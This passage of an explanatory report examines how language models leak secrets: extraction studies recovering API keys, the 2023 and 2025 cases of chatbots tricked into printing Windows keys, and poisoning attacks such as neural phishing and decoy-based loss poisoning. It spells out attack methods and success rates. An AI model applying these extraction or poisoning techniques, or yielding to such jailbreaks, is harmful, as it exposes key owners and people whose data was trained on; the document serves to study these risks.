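### What the attacks have recovered

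Early work on extraction looked at memorised text in general. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out the passages to which the model assigned the highest probability. They confirmed that hundreds were exact copies of training text, some with personal details. Nasr and colleagues later estimated that this was about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. Their own attacks extracted gigabytes of training data from open models such as Pythia and GPT-Neo, which suggests that the earlier figure was small more because of the limits of the attack than because GPT-2 had memorised so little.

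*CodexLeaks* applied the method to code generation. About 8% of its prompts (43) led to a confirmed leak, but this figure covers email addresses, medical details and other personal information as well as secrets. Some leaks concerned a different person from the one in the prompt. An attacker who asks for one firm's key may likewise get another's.

Three studies have counted keys separately:

| Study | Models attacked | Plausible keys | Confirmed keys | Share confirmed |
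|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Copilot | 2,702 | 200 | 7% |
| Nie and colleagues, six main types | Five open code models | 2,684 | 1,076 | 40% |
| Nie and colleagues, eight further types | The same five models | 1,139 | 81 | 7% |
| Ge and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS (average) | 181 | 8 | 4% |
| Ge and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 (average) | 302 | 6 | 2% |

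The studies define a "confirmed" key slightly differently. Huang and colleagues count keys they found on GitHub, and Ge and colleagues also had people check the context. Nie and colleagues count a key if the service accepted it, or if it was on GitHub and wasn't an obvious usage example. None of these totals separates keys that still worked from keys their owners had cancelled.

The 40% in the second row is much higher than the rest. Nie and colleagues had access to the models' probabilities and took their prompts from real files, which must have helped. The types of key probably mattered too. The largest group of recovered keys came from Stripe's test mode, which developers use to try out payments without moving money, and these keys are short and simple.

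The share fell to 7% when the same method was used on eight other types of key. For five of those types, the models wrote hundreds of plausible keys, but none were confirmed. Amazon's cloud access keys are very common on GitHub, but DESEC recovered only 11, probably because the models had mostly memorised the examples that people copy from documentation.

Huang and colleagues tried only three types of test key on the services that issued them. Two keys worked. The models had memorised both, but Stripe prints them as examples in its documentation, so extracting them exposed nobody's secret.

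The figures from Ge and colleagues could be too low, because they miss any key that has since disappeared from GitHub. They could also be too high, because the prompts contained hints, including sample values from leaks that earlier runs had confirmed. A model could repeat such a value from the prompt without having memorised it.

These studies looked mainly for API keys and similar credentials. The same method should work on licence keys, since an attacker can imitate an installation script as easily as a call to an online service. To test a licence key, though, she might need a copy of the program.

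### Extracting keys from text alone

Zhao and colleagues designed their attack for services that hide the probabilities DESEC needs.

Their victim models were the three open models that they had fine-tuned on 100 keys for each of five providers: OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Stripe and OpenRouter (a service that passes requests on to many models). The paper describes the keys as valid in one place and author-generated in another, so it is unclear whether every key was ever live. This hardly matters for measuring memorisation, because the researchers knew exactly which strings they had fine-tuned the models on.

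The attacker starts with the standard code for calling a provider's service and makes several versions of it by changing comments, spacing or variable names, adding code that never runs, or rewriting expressions as equivalent ones. She sends these versions to the target model and keeps the answers that have the right opening characters, alphabet and length for the provider's keys.

She then fine-tunes her own model, called a proxy, on the victim's answers. The proxy had not seen the keys before, so it learns about them only from those answers. If several answers agree on part of a key, the proxy learns that part more strongly than errors that appear only once. Because the proxy runs on her computer, she can read its probabilities and sample from it as often as she likes without sending the victim more queries. Zhao and colleagues drew ten candidates for each prompt and removed duplicates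 before applying their filters.

The table gives the number of keys recovered out of 100. The first number in each cell is for taking the victim's most likely continuation, and the second is for the full attack with the better of two proxies.

| Provider | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 50 → 57 | 37 → 45 | 48 → 54 |
| Google | 55 → 62 | 51 → 56 | 59 → 65 |
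| OpenAI | 4 → 6 | 10 → 13 | 14 → 17 |
| OpenRouter | 28 → 45 | 36 → 41 | 44 → 51 |
| Stripe (test keys) | 3 → 5 | 16 → 20 | 56 → 60 |
| Average | 28.0 → 35.0 | 30.0 → 35.0 | 44.2 → 49.4 |

The full attack therefore adds between five and seven keys per 100 on average. The paper gives the improvement as up to 57.1% in its introduction and up to 25.0% in its conclusion. The second figure fits the averages, since 35 keys is 25% more than 28.

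Anyone with the right surrounding code could have extracted most of the recovered keys without a proxy, by prompting the victim model once. Some of the remaining gain may come just from sampling, which gives the attacker several different tries, whereas taking the most likely continuation gives the same answer every time.

### Why most plausible keys are false

Even in this favourable setting, most of the plausible keys were made up. With StarCoder2-7B as the proxy and the lightest changes to the code, 24% of plausible Google keys and 23% of DeepSeek keys were real. The share was 8% for OpenRouter, 5% for Stripe and 2% for OpenAI.

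Sampling is part of the explanation. Each snippet contained one real key, so at most one of the different candidates for a prompt can be the key that belongs there. For example, if the model gives each correct character of Larkspur's key a probability of 0.9, it gets the whole key right 43% of the time. Ten attempts then produce about four copies of the real key and about six wrong versions. Removing duplicates leaves one copy of the real key, so roughly one candidate in seven is real.

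A 35-character key is much harder to extract, because at the same probability per character it comes out whole only 2.5% of the time. Ten attempts will include it about 22% of the time, but only about 2% of the candidates will be real. A leak can therefore be serious even when few candidates are real, if the attacker can test the candidates easily.

Length may therefore explain some of the differences between providers. Generating candidates took about twice as long for OpenAI and OpenRouter as for Google, which suggests that OpenAI and OpenRouter keys are longer. But the victim models reproduced far more OpenRouter keys than OpenAI keys, so length can't explain all of the differences.

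The Stripe average combines very different results for different victim models. About 10% of the plausible Stripe keys were real when the victim was LLaMA-3-8B, and fewer than 1% when it was DeepSeek-Coder-7B. The two models were trained on the same snippets, but they split text into tokens differently and had different training beforehand. The study doesn't test which of these differences matters.

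Changing the original code in the prompt heavily rather than lightly cut the share of real keys from 23% to 17% for DeepSeek and from 24% to 19% for Google, but hardly affected it for the other three providers. Heavily changed code still had the provider's name and the usual structure of a call, which may have been enough of a cue for the models to recall keys they had memorised well.

### Fine-tuned victims and deployed systems

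Fine-tuning on 100 snippets is very different from pretraining, because every snippet contained a key, whereas a key in pretraining data is a tiny part of the text. The prompts were also unusually good, since they appear to be edited versions of the code that the victim models were trained on.

Zhao and colleagues' results are therefore a better guide to what happens when a company fine-tunes a model on a small set of internal code full of keys. Even then, the share of keys recovered depends heavily on the details, and Yang and colleagues recovered at most about 6% of the keys in their much larger set of Java files. The better evidence on pretraining comes from Nie and colleagues, because they attacked open models as released, without first training them on any keys.

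Zhao and colleagues also gave three deployed systems the same code prompt. Qwen3-27B returned two DeepSeek keys and one Google key, GPT-Codex 5.3 returned one DeepSeek key, and Claude Haiku 4.5 returned two. All six keys matched code on GitHub. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try the keys on the services.

The matches make it very unlikely that the systems invented these keys. But the keys may have been inactive or never secret, since people also publish cancelled keys and example keys. If a system can search the web while it answers, a match also doesn't prove that it memorised the key. The paper presents the six keys as representative examples and gives no success rate, so this test can't show how often an ordinary user would get a key from these systems.

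None of these studies tested the leading models on sale in December 2026. The newest evidence on deployed systems is the small test by Zhao and colleagues, and the commercial models that Ge and colleagues attacked are older still. Results for newer models are hard to predict because larger models tend to memorise more, but developers may also have removed more keys from the training data or trained the models to refuse more often. Refusals are weak evidence of safety, because the models that Ge and colleagues tested refused many direct requests and still wrote real keys into test code.

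## Have AI systems given out working licence keys?

Chatbots have given out Windows keys that Windows accepted, most famously in June 2023, after users found ways round the chatbots' refusals. Many of the keys were setup keys that Microsoft publishes on its website. There is no good evidence that any of them activated a modern version of Windows on a computer that wasn't already entitled to it.

### The Windows keys of 2023

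On 16 June 2023, a Twitter user called Sid posted some Windows 10 Pro keys that he had got from ChatGPT. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT can now generate working Windows 11 keys for free* describes an image he posted of Windows accepting one of them. He also got keys from Google's chatbot Bard, and seemed to upgrade a computer from Windows 11 Home to Pro with a key from a chatbot. His post had more than 12 million views, according to Laptop Mag's *Is ChatGPT handing out free Windows license keys?*

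Other people soon tried it. Neowin's *ChatGPT and Google Bard used to generate working kind of Windows 10* reports that ChatGPT gave lists of Windows 10 and Windows 11 keys, and that Bard gave a single Windows 11 key. It doesn't say whether anyone at Neowin entered the keys.

Hypertext's *Confusion as ChatGPT generates working Windows 11 keys* (2023) describes a test in which ChatGPT refused to give any keys, but Bard gave five, two of which let the testers begin an upgrade to Windows 11 Pro. They didn't confirm that the upgrade finished or that Windows activated. Microsoft's chatbot Bing also gave codes, but labelled them generic and warned that they might not work. Hypertext also asked for codes for games on Steam, an online shop, but got no usable ones. Hypertext doesn't say whether the chatbots refused or gave codes that failed.

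The chatbots' comments on the keys were unreliable. ChatGPT's answer to Neowin labelled the Windows 11 keys as fictional, and Bard's answer attributed its key to an old computer. In *How can ChatGPT generate Windows keys*, Gülen (2023) asked ChatGPT where the keys came from, and the reply was that it could print them if they were in its training data. That is plausible, but the reply is not evidence for it, because a language model keeps no record of where it learned a string.

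Gülen reports that the keys matched ones on Microsoft's website, and Laptop Mag found most, if not all, of them there.

None of these articles quotes a statement from OpenAI, Google or Microsoft about the keys. ChatGPT refused when Hypertext tried the request, which suggests that OpenAI blocked it within about two weeks of Sid's post.

### Why Windows accepts a key that gives no licence

Windows uses several kinds of key, and some of them are only for setting up a computer.

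| Kind of key | Who has it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| KMS client key | Anyone, since Microsoft publishes a list | Prepares a computer to activate against a Key Management Services (KMS) host on its local network |
| Default key | Anyone, since people post these keys in support forums | Switches Windows to another edition without activating it |
| Retail key | Someone who has bought Windows | Activates that person's copy |
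| Multiple Activation Key | An organisation with a volume licence | Activates many of the organisation's computers directly with Microsoft |
| KMS host key | An organisation with a volume licence | Activates the organisation's KMS host |

The keys Gülen identified are KMS client keys. Microsoft lists one for each edition, and Windows 10 Pro and Windows 11 Pro share a key. Computers with volume-licensed editions normally have the right key already, so an administrator needs the list only in special cases, such as converting a retail copy. Anyone can check a chatbot's output against this list in a minute or two.

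Default keys work slightly differently. In Microsoft Learn's *Windows 10 11 Pro product key* (2026), a thread on Microsoft's support forum, a volunteer moderator recommends a generic Pro key that isn't on the KMS list. The moderator explains that Windows can change edition without contacting the activation servers, but that online activation checks reject generic keys. A computer can therefore accept such a key and switch to Pro without being licensed for it. This is a volunteer's advice, not official documentation, but it fits what Sid and Hypertext saw.

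Some users said in 2023 that the chatbots' keys had fully activated Windows. Laptop Mag didn't believe them, but they may have seen Windows activate. If a computer already had a digital licence for Pro, Windows could have activated from that licence once the generic key had switched the edition. A KMS client key could also have activated an office computer through the employer's KMS host. In both cases, the licence would not have come from the chatbot. None of the articles reports that anyone checked for either possibility.

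Later records of the case can be misleading. *ChatGPT and Bard Tricked into Providing Windows Serial Numbers, Enabling Software Piracy* (2023) is an entry in an incident database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Its AI-written summary calls the serial numbers valid and says that the incident violated intellectual property rights. The numbers were valid for starting an upgrade, but the news reports don't show that anyone got a licence from them. Someone counting incidents from the database alone would probably classify this one as theft.

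### The cases reported in 2025

In early 2025, Microsoft's assistant Copilot gave users a guide to activating Windows 11 without a licence, including a script that performed the activation. According to Windows Central's *ChatGPT falls for a "dead grandma" scam and generates Microsoft Windows 7*, several users succeeded, and Microsoft has since blocked such requests. Copilot didn't give out a key, but its guide was apparently more useful for getting Windows free than any of the keys from 2023.

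The article mainly covers a set of Windows 7 keys that a ChatGPT user had posted on Reddit. The keys seem to have come from GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and included some for the Ultimate, Professional and Home Premium editions. Windows Central didn't test them, and several people on Reddit said they didn't work.

The article presents the keys as a classic example of hallucination, which they may be. But an old key can also fail because Microsoft has blocked it, so the failures don't show whether ChatGPT invented the keys or repeated real ones that no longer worked. The article quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on ChatGPT's tendency to hallucinate, but he was not talking about these keys.

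A case published on 8 July 2025 got more attention. *ChatGPT Guessing Game Leads To Users Extracting Free Windows OS Keys* (Figueroa, 2025) described a method that had made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini print Windows 10 keys. Figueroa manages 0DIN, a programme that pays people to report flaws in AI systems. A researcher had submitted the method to 0DIN the year before.

The models gave out a mixture of Home, Pro and Enterprise keys. Figueroa says the keys were temporary, were not unique and often appeared on public forums. He also says one key was valid, but doesn't say who tested it or how. "Valid" could mean that the key activated Windows, or only that Windows accepted it during setup. The second meaning better fits his description of the keys as temporary and widely shared, but the first is still possible.

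Tangermann says in *Clever Jailbreak Makes ChatGPT Give Away Pirated Windows Activation Keys* that the keys almost certainly came from forum posts in ChatGPT's training data. This is likely if Figueroa's description is right, but neither of them identifies the posts. The evidence also doesn't support the headline's term "activation keys", because nobody describes activating a computer with one of the keys.

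None of the reports on this case quotes OpenAI or Microsoft. After Figueroa's post came out, TechSpot entered the same request and ChatGPT refused, on the grounds that sharing real serial numbers would break licence agreements. TechSpot took this as a sign that OpenAI had fixed the problem, but the refusal is weak evidence because Figueroa says ChatGPT had sometimes refused before.

News and web searches in December 2026 found no newer case of a chatbot giving out working licence keys. Chatbots may have become better at refusing, or journalists may have lost interest in a trick they had already covered twice. A YouTuber did get working keys for much older software (Windows 95, 98 and ME) from ChatGPT, according to Windows Report's *YouTuber tricks ChatGPT into sharing working product keys for Windows 95*, but ChatGPT may have made those keys up rather than recalled them from its training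 data.

### The Wells Fargo key

TechSpot reports that one of the keys in the 2025 case was a private key belonging to the American bank Wells Fargo. This claim is more serious because a company's own volume key, unlike a setup key, can activate Windows. A stranger with the key might be able to use licences the bank had paid for.

TechSpot attributes the claim to a remark Figueroa made to The Register, a technology news site. Windows Central's *ChatGPT falls for another Windows license key scam* states it as fact without adding evidence. Tangermann quotes a different remark from the same interview and doesn't mention the bank. Figueroa's own post doesn't mention it either, and says only that the keys were not unique.

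The claim therefore depends on one man's remark, and the later reports don't explain how he knew whose key it was. A Windows key doesn't contain its owner's name. Perhaps someone had posted the key online and said it came from Wells Fargo. If so, it could have been the bank's own volume key or a generic key someone found on one of the bank's computers. Figueroa blacked out the key in his published example, so readers can't check it, and none of these reports quotes the bank.

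A Windows key can leak and spread. Ferreira (2026), in *Retired Microsoft Engineer details the story*, describes a leaked Windows XP key that became famous long before ChatGPT existed. But if Figueroa's description of the keys as common on public forums includes the Wells Fargo key, that key had already leaked and ChatGPT only repeated it. The claim is plausible but unconfirmed, and it is not good evidence that a chatbot has revealed a company's secret.

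### Nobody needed to poison the data

None of the reports suggests that an attacker had tampered with ChatGPT's or Bard's training data. An attacker would have had no reason to do so for the setup keys, because Microsoft had published them and other people had copied them, so models could easily memorise them without help.

The output alone can't rule out poisoning, since a planted key looks like any other. The 2023 keys match Microsoft's list, so poisoning isn't needed to explain them. Forum posts would explain the 2025 keys too, but this is less certain because none of the reports traces those keys to a particular page.

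A news search in December 2026 found no case of someone poisoning a model in real use to make it give out keys. The search didn't cover incident databases or research papers. A successful attack might also go unnoticed, especially if the attacker used the secret quietly. The lack of reports is therefore only modest evidence that nobody has done it.

Journalists write about poisoning as a threat to businesses. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, warns that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model. That figure is for changing a model's behaviour, and making a model reveal a stranger's key is a much more specific goal.

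### Why not search the data directly?

If a key is in public training data, a thief can search the data for it without using the model. This is a strong argument against treating models as an important source of stolen keys. Ayrey found 221,303 live credentials by scanning public datasets, while the most productive extraction study confirmed 1,076 keys from five code models, and some of those keys may no longer have worked.

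A direct search also gives better information, because it finds the exact key and the file around it, which often shows what the key is for. A model may give a dozen plausible keys of which one is real. A thief can do serious damage with a single key. Ayrey reports that one of the secrets in his scan gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data, covering an estimated 3.7% of the world's population, or about 300 million people.

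Few thieves could scan 7.6 petabytes, but they can steal keys directly from web servers. For *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, hrbrmstr (2026) put decoy credentials for Amazon's cloud service on web servers. Over six days, someone using six rented machines stole 53 of them and tried each one on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of taking it. A model trained on the same files would probably not be available for months, and by then the owners might have cancelled their keys.

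Thieves can also take keys from AI services without extracting anything from a model's memory. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dragos put decoy secrets into two million prompts. The decoys revealed three breaches at AI providers, theft of prompts, and cases where providers had ignored settings that should have stopped them from keeping data. A key that leaks after someone has typed it into a chatbot may therefore have been stolen in a breach of this kind, without the model having memorised it.

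Licence keys for popular programs are even easier to find. Tangermann notes that people often resell or pirate Windows 10 keys online. A chatbot may be convenient for someone who doesn't know where to look, but it gives a determined pirate nothing they couldn't already get.

The argument is weaker when the owner has deleted the page. A model trained before the deletion may still have memorised the key, and owners don't always revoke a key when they delete the page it was on. In May 2026, the makers of LiteLLM, a tool that many AI developers use, accidentally published a file containing the master key to one of their internal systems. They noticed and removed the file, but Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that they didn't revoke the key.

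In October, an attacker used it to get into the system and take an access token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code on GitHub. The attacker then released a version of the tool that stole its users' credentials. It was available for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times.

No model seems to have been involved in this attack, and Martin doesn't say how the attacker got the key. The attack shows only that a key can still be useful five months after its owner has deleted the file. Web archives and copied datasets keep deleted pages, so a thief may still find the key by searching them. The thief would need a model only if its developer had kept a copy of the page and no public collection had.

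Private fine-tuning data is a clearer exception. Suppose Larkspur fine-tunes a support chatbot on years of emails to its customers, many of them containing licence keys. A stranger can't search those emails, but she can ask the chatbot questions. Zhao and colleagues recovered more than a third of the keys in a similar situation, but they had unusually good prompts. A stranger would have to guess how Larkspur's emails were worded.

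This is also a situation where poisoning could be worthwhile. The stranger can't read Larkspur's emails, but she may be able to add to them by writing to the support address.

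## Can poisoned text make a model reveal a key the attacker has never seen?

Yes, researchers have done this with short numbers in laboratory tests. They added poisoned text to a model's training data and then recovered secrets of six to twelve digits that the poison didn't contain. They haven't shown that this works on long random keys made of letters and digits.

In all of these attacks, the secret comes from the victim's own data. The attacker only adds text that changes how the model learns it.

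### Influence matters more than copies

Suppose an attacker has narrowed Larkspur's key down to two possibilities and wants to know which is real. If she publishes many copies of one, the model will memorise it whether or not it is Larkspur's, so she would find it harder to tell which key was in the original data.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore try to increase the secret's influence, meaning how much its presence changes the trained model. They illustrate the idea with a much simpler kind of model, which labels an item by a vote among, say, the five most similar items in its training data. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain photo of a cat was in the data. She adds four copies of the photo, two labelled "cat" and two labelled "dog", plus a slightly altered copy labelled "dog". If the original photo was in the data, it votes along with the four exact copies and "cat" wins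 by three to two. If it wasn't, the altered copy gets the fifth vote and "dog" wins.

A single record can't decide the result so neatly in a neural network, but the same idea worked on an image classifier. Tramèr and colleagues added eight poisoned samples for each picture they targeted, and could then identify 59% of the pictures that had been in the training data, compared with 7% without poison. In both cases they wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the pictures that hadn't been there. Poisoning made the most difference for records that would otherwise have been hardest to identify.

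### Correcting for obvious guesses

Tramèr and colleagues tested the idea on text by training small versions of GPT-2 on about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. They added a canary, which was 125 tokens of text followed by a random six-digit number. The attacker knew the text but not the number, so she gave the model the text followed by each of the million possible numbers and ranked the numbers by loss. The results are averages over 2,025 combinations of text and number.

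Ranking by loss alone gave an average exposure of 3.1 bits, less than one digit's worth of information, because the model still rated obvious numbers such as 123456 as more likely.

The attacker can correct for this with shadow models, which are comparison models that she trains on similar text without the secret. She scores each candidate as follows:

score = log p(victim model) − average of log p(shadow models)

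Here p is the probability that a model gives to the candidate after the known text. Suppose the victim model's log-probability is −10 for 123456 and −16 for the true secret, so 123456 looks like the better guess. The shadow models also average −10 for 123456, but −21 for the secret. The score is therefore 0 for 123456 and 5 for the secret, so the secret ranks higher.

Without any poison, this correction, called calibration, raised average exposure to 7.1 bits with two shadow models and to 7.4 bits with more. It also raised the share of canaries that the attacker could find within 100 guesses from 0.1% to 10%.

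### Poison before and after the secret

Prefix poisoning changes the text that comes before the secret. Tramèr and colleagues found that a number was more exposed when it followed text the model predicted poorly, such as source code or random tokens. Passages in languages such as Chinese and Russian didn't increase exposure.

For this attack, the attacker needs some control over the victim's documents. She might write the template that users fill in with their secrets. Or she could send the victim a message just before the victim writes down a secret. Developers often build training sets by joining a person's texts end to end, so her message could appear right before the secret in the training data.

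Suffix poisoning doesn't need that control. The attacker takes the text she knows comes before the secret and adds many copies of it to the training data, each followed by a row of zeros. The model then assigns a high probability to zeros coming next and a tiny probability to every other number. As a result, the one record that contains the true number makes a larger relative difference to that number's probability.

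| Attacker's method | Average exposure (maximum 19.9 bits) |
|---|---|
| Loss alone | 3.1 |
| Poisoning, no shadow models | 7.3 |
| Shadow models, no poisoning | 7.4 |
| Shadow models and suffix poisoning | 9.2 |
| Shadow models and both kinds of poisoning | 11.4 |

The last row is the study's main result on text. With 64 insertions, only about 0.3% of the dataset, the median number of guesses fell from 9,018 to 230, and the attacker found 42% of the canaries within 100 guesses. To get this result, the attacker must choose the text before the secret as well as add poison. An attacker who can't choose that text gains 1.8 bits over shadow models alone, which cuts the guesses by a factor of about 3.5.

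Poisoning alone helped the attacker about as much as shadow models alone. This matters for large models, because training even one shadow model of that size may cost too much, while publishing some web pages is cheap. Poisoning helped as long as the attacker knew at least the last eight of the 125 tokens before the secret, or about six English words, and it helped more when she knew more of them.

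The attack needs the model's probabilities, because a model that has learned to predict zeros would probably print zeros if asked for the number. The attacker also has to score every candidate, which she can do for a million numbers, but Larkspur's key has 2.8 trillion possible values. Even if she could score them all, and the model leaked 11.4 of the key's 41.4 bits, about a billion wrong keys would rank above the right one. A longer secret might leak more bits in total, but the study only tested six-digit numbers.

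### Teaching a model to memorise

In *Teach LLMs to Phish*, Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) describe an attack they call neural phishing. It makes the model print the secret, so the attacker doesn't need the model's probabilities.

The poison consists of fake records, each with ordinary-looking text followed by a made-up number. After training on enough of these, the model seems to learn to memorise numbers that follow such text. It then memorises the victim's number after seeing it only once or twice. Schwarzschild and colleagues saw a similar effect without an attacker, when rare canaries became much easier to extract from a model that had also trained on more frequent ones.

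Panda and colleagues tested the attack on Pythia, a family of open models. In most tests, they trained a model with 2.8 billion weights on the Enron emails, and the secret was a 12-digit number that appeared twice. For each setting, they trained at least 100 models with new poisons and secrets. They counted an attack as successful only if the model printed every digit correctly.

The attacker never recovered a secret without poison, but succeeded 10% of the time with 50 poisoned records made from random sentences. Adding more copies of the same poison eventually weakened the attack, because the model memorised the number in the poison instead of the secret. A small change to the wording prevented this and raised the success rate to about 15%.

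The attack worked much better when the poison resembled the victim's record. In one set of tests, the secret followed a short biography of its owner. Poison based on a biography of the American statesman Alexander Hamilton, who had no connection to the owner, recovered the secret 40% of the time. When the poison used the same text as the victim's record, 25 copies were enough to recover the secret about two-thirds of the time.

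The attacker didn't need that exact text to query the model either. Changing details in the prompt, such as the person's name and employer, raised the success rate further, to 80% in some tests. The model had apparently linked the number to a kind of text rather than one exact wording. This could make it harder to steal one particular person's secret from a dataset of many similar records. In a test with ten secrets, though, Panda and colleagues could often extract about five, using 100 poisoned records for each secret and text very close to the real records.

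The abstract of Panda and colleagues' paper gives success rates of 10% to 50%, while the diagram in the introduction gives 10% to 80%. The rates vary mostly with how much the attacker knows and how often the secret appears in the training data.

The attack also succeeded more often on larger models, across sizes of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, and on models with more pretraining. Panda and colleagues expect still larger models to be more vulnerable, but they didn't have the computing power to test this.

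Longer secrets were harder to recover. Even with 100 poisoned records that used the victim's own text, Panda and colleagues recovered 21-digit secrets at most 1% of the time if the secret appeared once, and nearly 20% of the time if it appeared twice. In the failed attempts with 12-digit secrets, the model often got the first six to nine digits right and then repeated them.

### The poison has to come first

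In all of these tests, the model trained on the poison before the secret. If it trains on similar poison afterwards, it may forget the secret. An attacker can't control the order if the poison and the secret are in the same shuffled dataset. But if she poisons the pretraining data and the secret is in a company's fine-tuning data, the poison always comes first.

The attacker then needs the effect of the poisoning to last through any training that comes before the model sees the secret. To test this, Panda and colleagues took a model about a third of the way through pretraining, added 50 poisoned records, and trained it for another 10,000 steps on clean Wikipedia text. They then trained it on the secret and recovered the secret about 30% of the time. With a model that had finished pretraining, the rate was still almost 10%.

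These results depended on the attacker knowing something about the record. When the poison was made of random sentences, even a short delay before the secret reduced the success rate.

The model can also forget the secret itself. In most tests, Panda and colleagues queried the model right after it had trained on the secret, but a real attacker has to wait until the company finishes training. The success rate was still high after 400 further steps, especially when the attacker combined the answers to 100 slightly different prompts, but it was zero after 1,000. In the test with ten secrets, the attacker could still recover at least one of them more than 20% of the time after 4,000 steps, but not after 10,000.

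This may not protect a victim with a small dataset. At 64 examples per step, as in these tests, one pass through a company's 20,000 support emails would take about 313 steps, so a secret anywhere in the last pass would still be recent enough to extract.

Panda and colleagues didn't release their code with their paper because of concerns about responsible disclosure. Other researchers therefore had to rebuild the attack to check it.

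### Making the wrong answers less likely

In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) try to make the secret stand out by lowering the probability of other answers. The attacker adds decoy records that match the victim's record but have a wrong number in place of the secret. Training on the victim's data lowers the loss on the true number, while the poison raises the loss on the decoys. This leaves the true number at a narrow low point in the loss, which the model can fit only by memorising the number exactly.

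In the strongest version, the attacker controls the training objective, meaning the quantity that training tries to minimise. She changes it to:

total loss = loss on ordinary data − α × loss on decoys

The number α sets the strength of the poison. Because of the minus sign, the model can lower the total by getting the decoys wrong. The attacker can't see the victim's data or the finished weights, and can only query the model afterwards.

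In the weaker version, the attacker can only add training data, and the victim trains on it normally. She uses a similar model to help choose text to add to each decoy, so that training on the decoy makes its wrong number less likely in the victim's record.

Al Mamun and colleagues targeted 100 secrets at once, including made-up social security and credit card numbers. The table shows how many of these secrets had a probability above 0.5 of being produced after training, for four of the nine language models. An attacker who tried twice would have at least a 75% chance of getting such a secret.

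| Model | No attack | Control of the training objective | Poisoned data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 (82 million weights) | 0% | 99% | 54% |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 1% | 100% | 76% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 0% | 99% | 98% |

Across the nine models, results ranged from 99% to 100% when the attacker controlled the objective and from 54% to 100% with poisoned data alone. The paper's introduction reports up to 86% for poisoned data alone, which doesn't match the results table. The 86% is the average for the nine models at a threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.5.

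The data-only attack worked best on the three Llama models, which had memorised none of the secrets without poison. Most of them are much larger than the other models, and Al Mamun and colleagues also fine-tuned them differently, by training a small set of added weights. The tests don't show which of these differences mattered.

The data-only result is more important because an attacker who controls the training objective already has a lot of access. The data-only attack also worked on models that read images. Al Mamun and colleagues hid secrets in 100 medical forms, and between 83% and 90% of the secrets ended up with a probability above 0.5.

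The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard reasoning tests, so the victim might not notice anything wrong. Differential privacy stopped a poisoned model from printing the secret, though Al Mamun and colleagues dispute that it removes every trace.

More decoys didn't always help. In one test, the clean model gave a secret nine-digit number a probability of about 0.002. This rose to 0.09 with 50 decoys and 0.44 with 100, but 500 or 1,000 decoys worked less well than 100. Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that too many decoys push the loss around the secret too high. This is puzzling, because a higher loss on wrong answers should make the right one stand out more. Perhaps the poison outweighed what little the model learned from the true record, but they didn't test this.

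At 100 decoys per secret, an attacker targeting 100 secrets needs 10,000 poisoned records. That is about 5% of the total if the victim has 200,000 records of its own, as in the image tests. By comparison, Panda and colleagues usually added 100 records or fewer to target one secret.

### Can the attacker make decoys without the secret?

Al Mamun and colleagues define decoys as coming from the secret's neighbourhood, meaning the strings that differ from it in no more than a set number of positions. This is a problem because an attacker who doesn't know the secret can't tell which strings those are.

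In the paper's worked example, by contrast, the attacker takes the text that comes before a person's social security number and adds random numbers after it. She can do this without knowing the real number, but random numbers are rarely close to it. A random nine-digit number differs from any given one in about eight positions on average, and only about three in a million differ in one or two.

If the decoys in the experiments were close to the secrets, whoever made them needed to know the secrets, so the results don't show that a real attacker could do the same. If the decoys were random, a real attacker could make them, but the explanation about the secret's neighbourhood needs changing. The paper describes random numbers for the attack that controls the training objective. For the data-only attack, it starts from a set of neighbouring numbers and doesn't explain how an attacker would get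 them. Reporting how far the decoys were from the secrets would show which case applies.

Random decoys could plausibly still work. A hundred random nine-digit numbers contain each digit about ten times in every position. Training against all of them makes every digit less likely in every position, while the true record makes only the right digits more likely. The decoys would need to share the text before the secret, but they wouldn't need to be close to the secret itself. With Larkspur's alphabet of 36 characters, 100 decoys would contain each character only about three times per position, so she might need more.

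Either way, the attacker has to know the rest of the victim's record. In the worked example, the poisoned text includes the name of the person whose number she wants. For Larkspur, she would need to know the lines before the key, perhaps including the customer's name. For the data-only attack, she also needs a substitute model with the same architecture as the target model.

### One dishonest participant in shared training

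An attacker could more plausibly control the training objective in federated learning, where several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. Each trains a copy on its own records and sends only the updated weights to a central server. The server averages them and sends the result back for another round. A dishonest participant can train its copy however it likes.

Al Mamun and colleagues tested this with ten participants, one of them dishonest, and the secrets were in the others' data. Although the attacker had only a tenth of the weight in the average, between 83% and 100% of the secrets ended up with a probability above 0.5. Without the attack, the highest figure was 7%.

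The amount of training probably helped. Training ran for 80 rounds, and each participant went through its data ten times per round, so one that took part in every round would have trained on each secret 800 times. Even the clean models showed some memorisation, giving up to 23% of secrets a probability above 0.1.

Al Mamun and colleagues also tested four existing defences on GPT-2 Small. Two let the attacker's updates through, and one of these rejected honest updates instead. A third blocked the attacker but also rejected several honest participants. The fourth, AlignIns, blocked only the attacker. It compares the direction of each participant's update with the overall direction.

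### Without knowing what comes before the secret

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) study an attacker who knows only the general subject of the victim's data. A company collects questions and answers from users to fine-tune a model. The attacker is one of those users and wants to recover the questions that others contributed.

The attacker's poisoned text trains the model to answer a request for a question on a given topic with one that she contributed. If the model generalises from this, it will answer similar requests with questions that other people contributed. After training, she asks the model for questions on hundreds of topics and reads only the text it returns.

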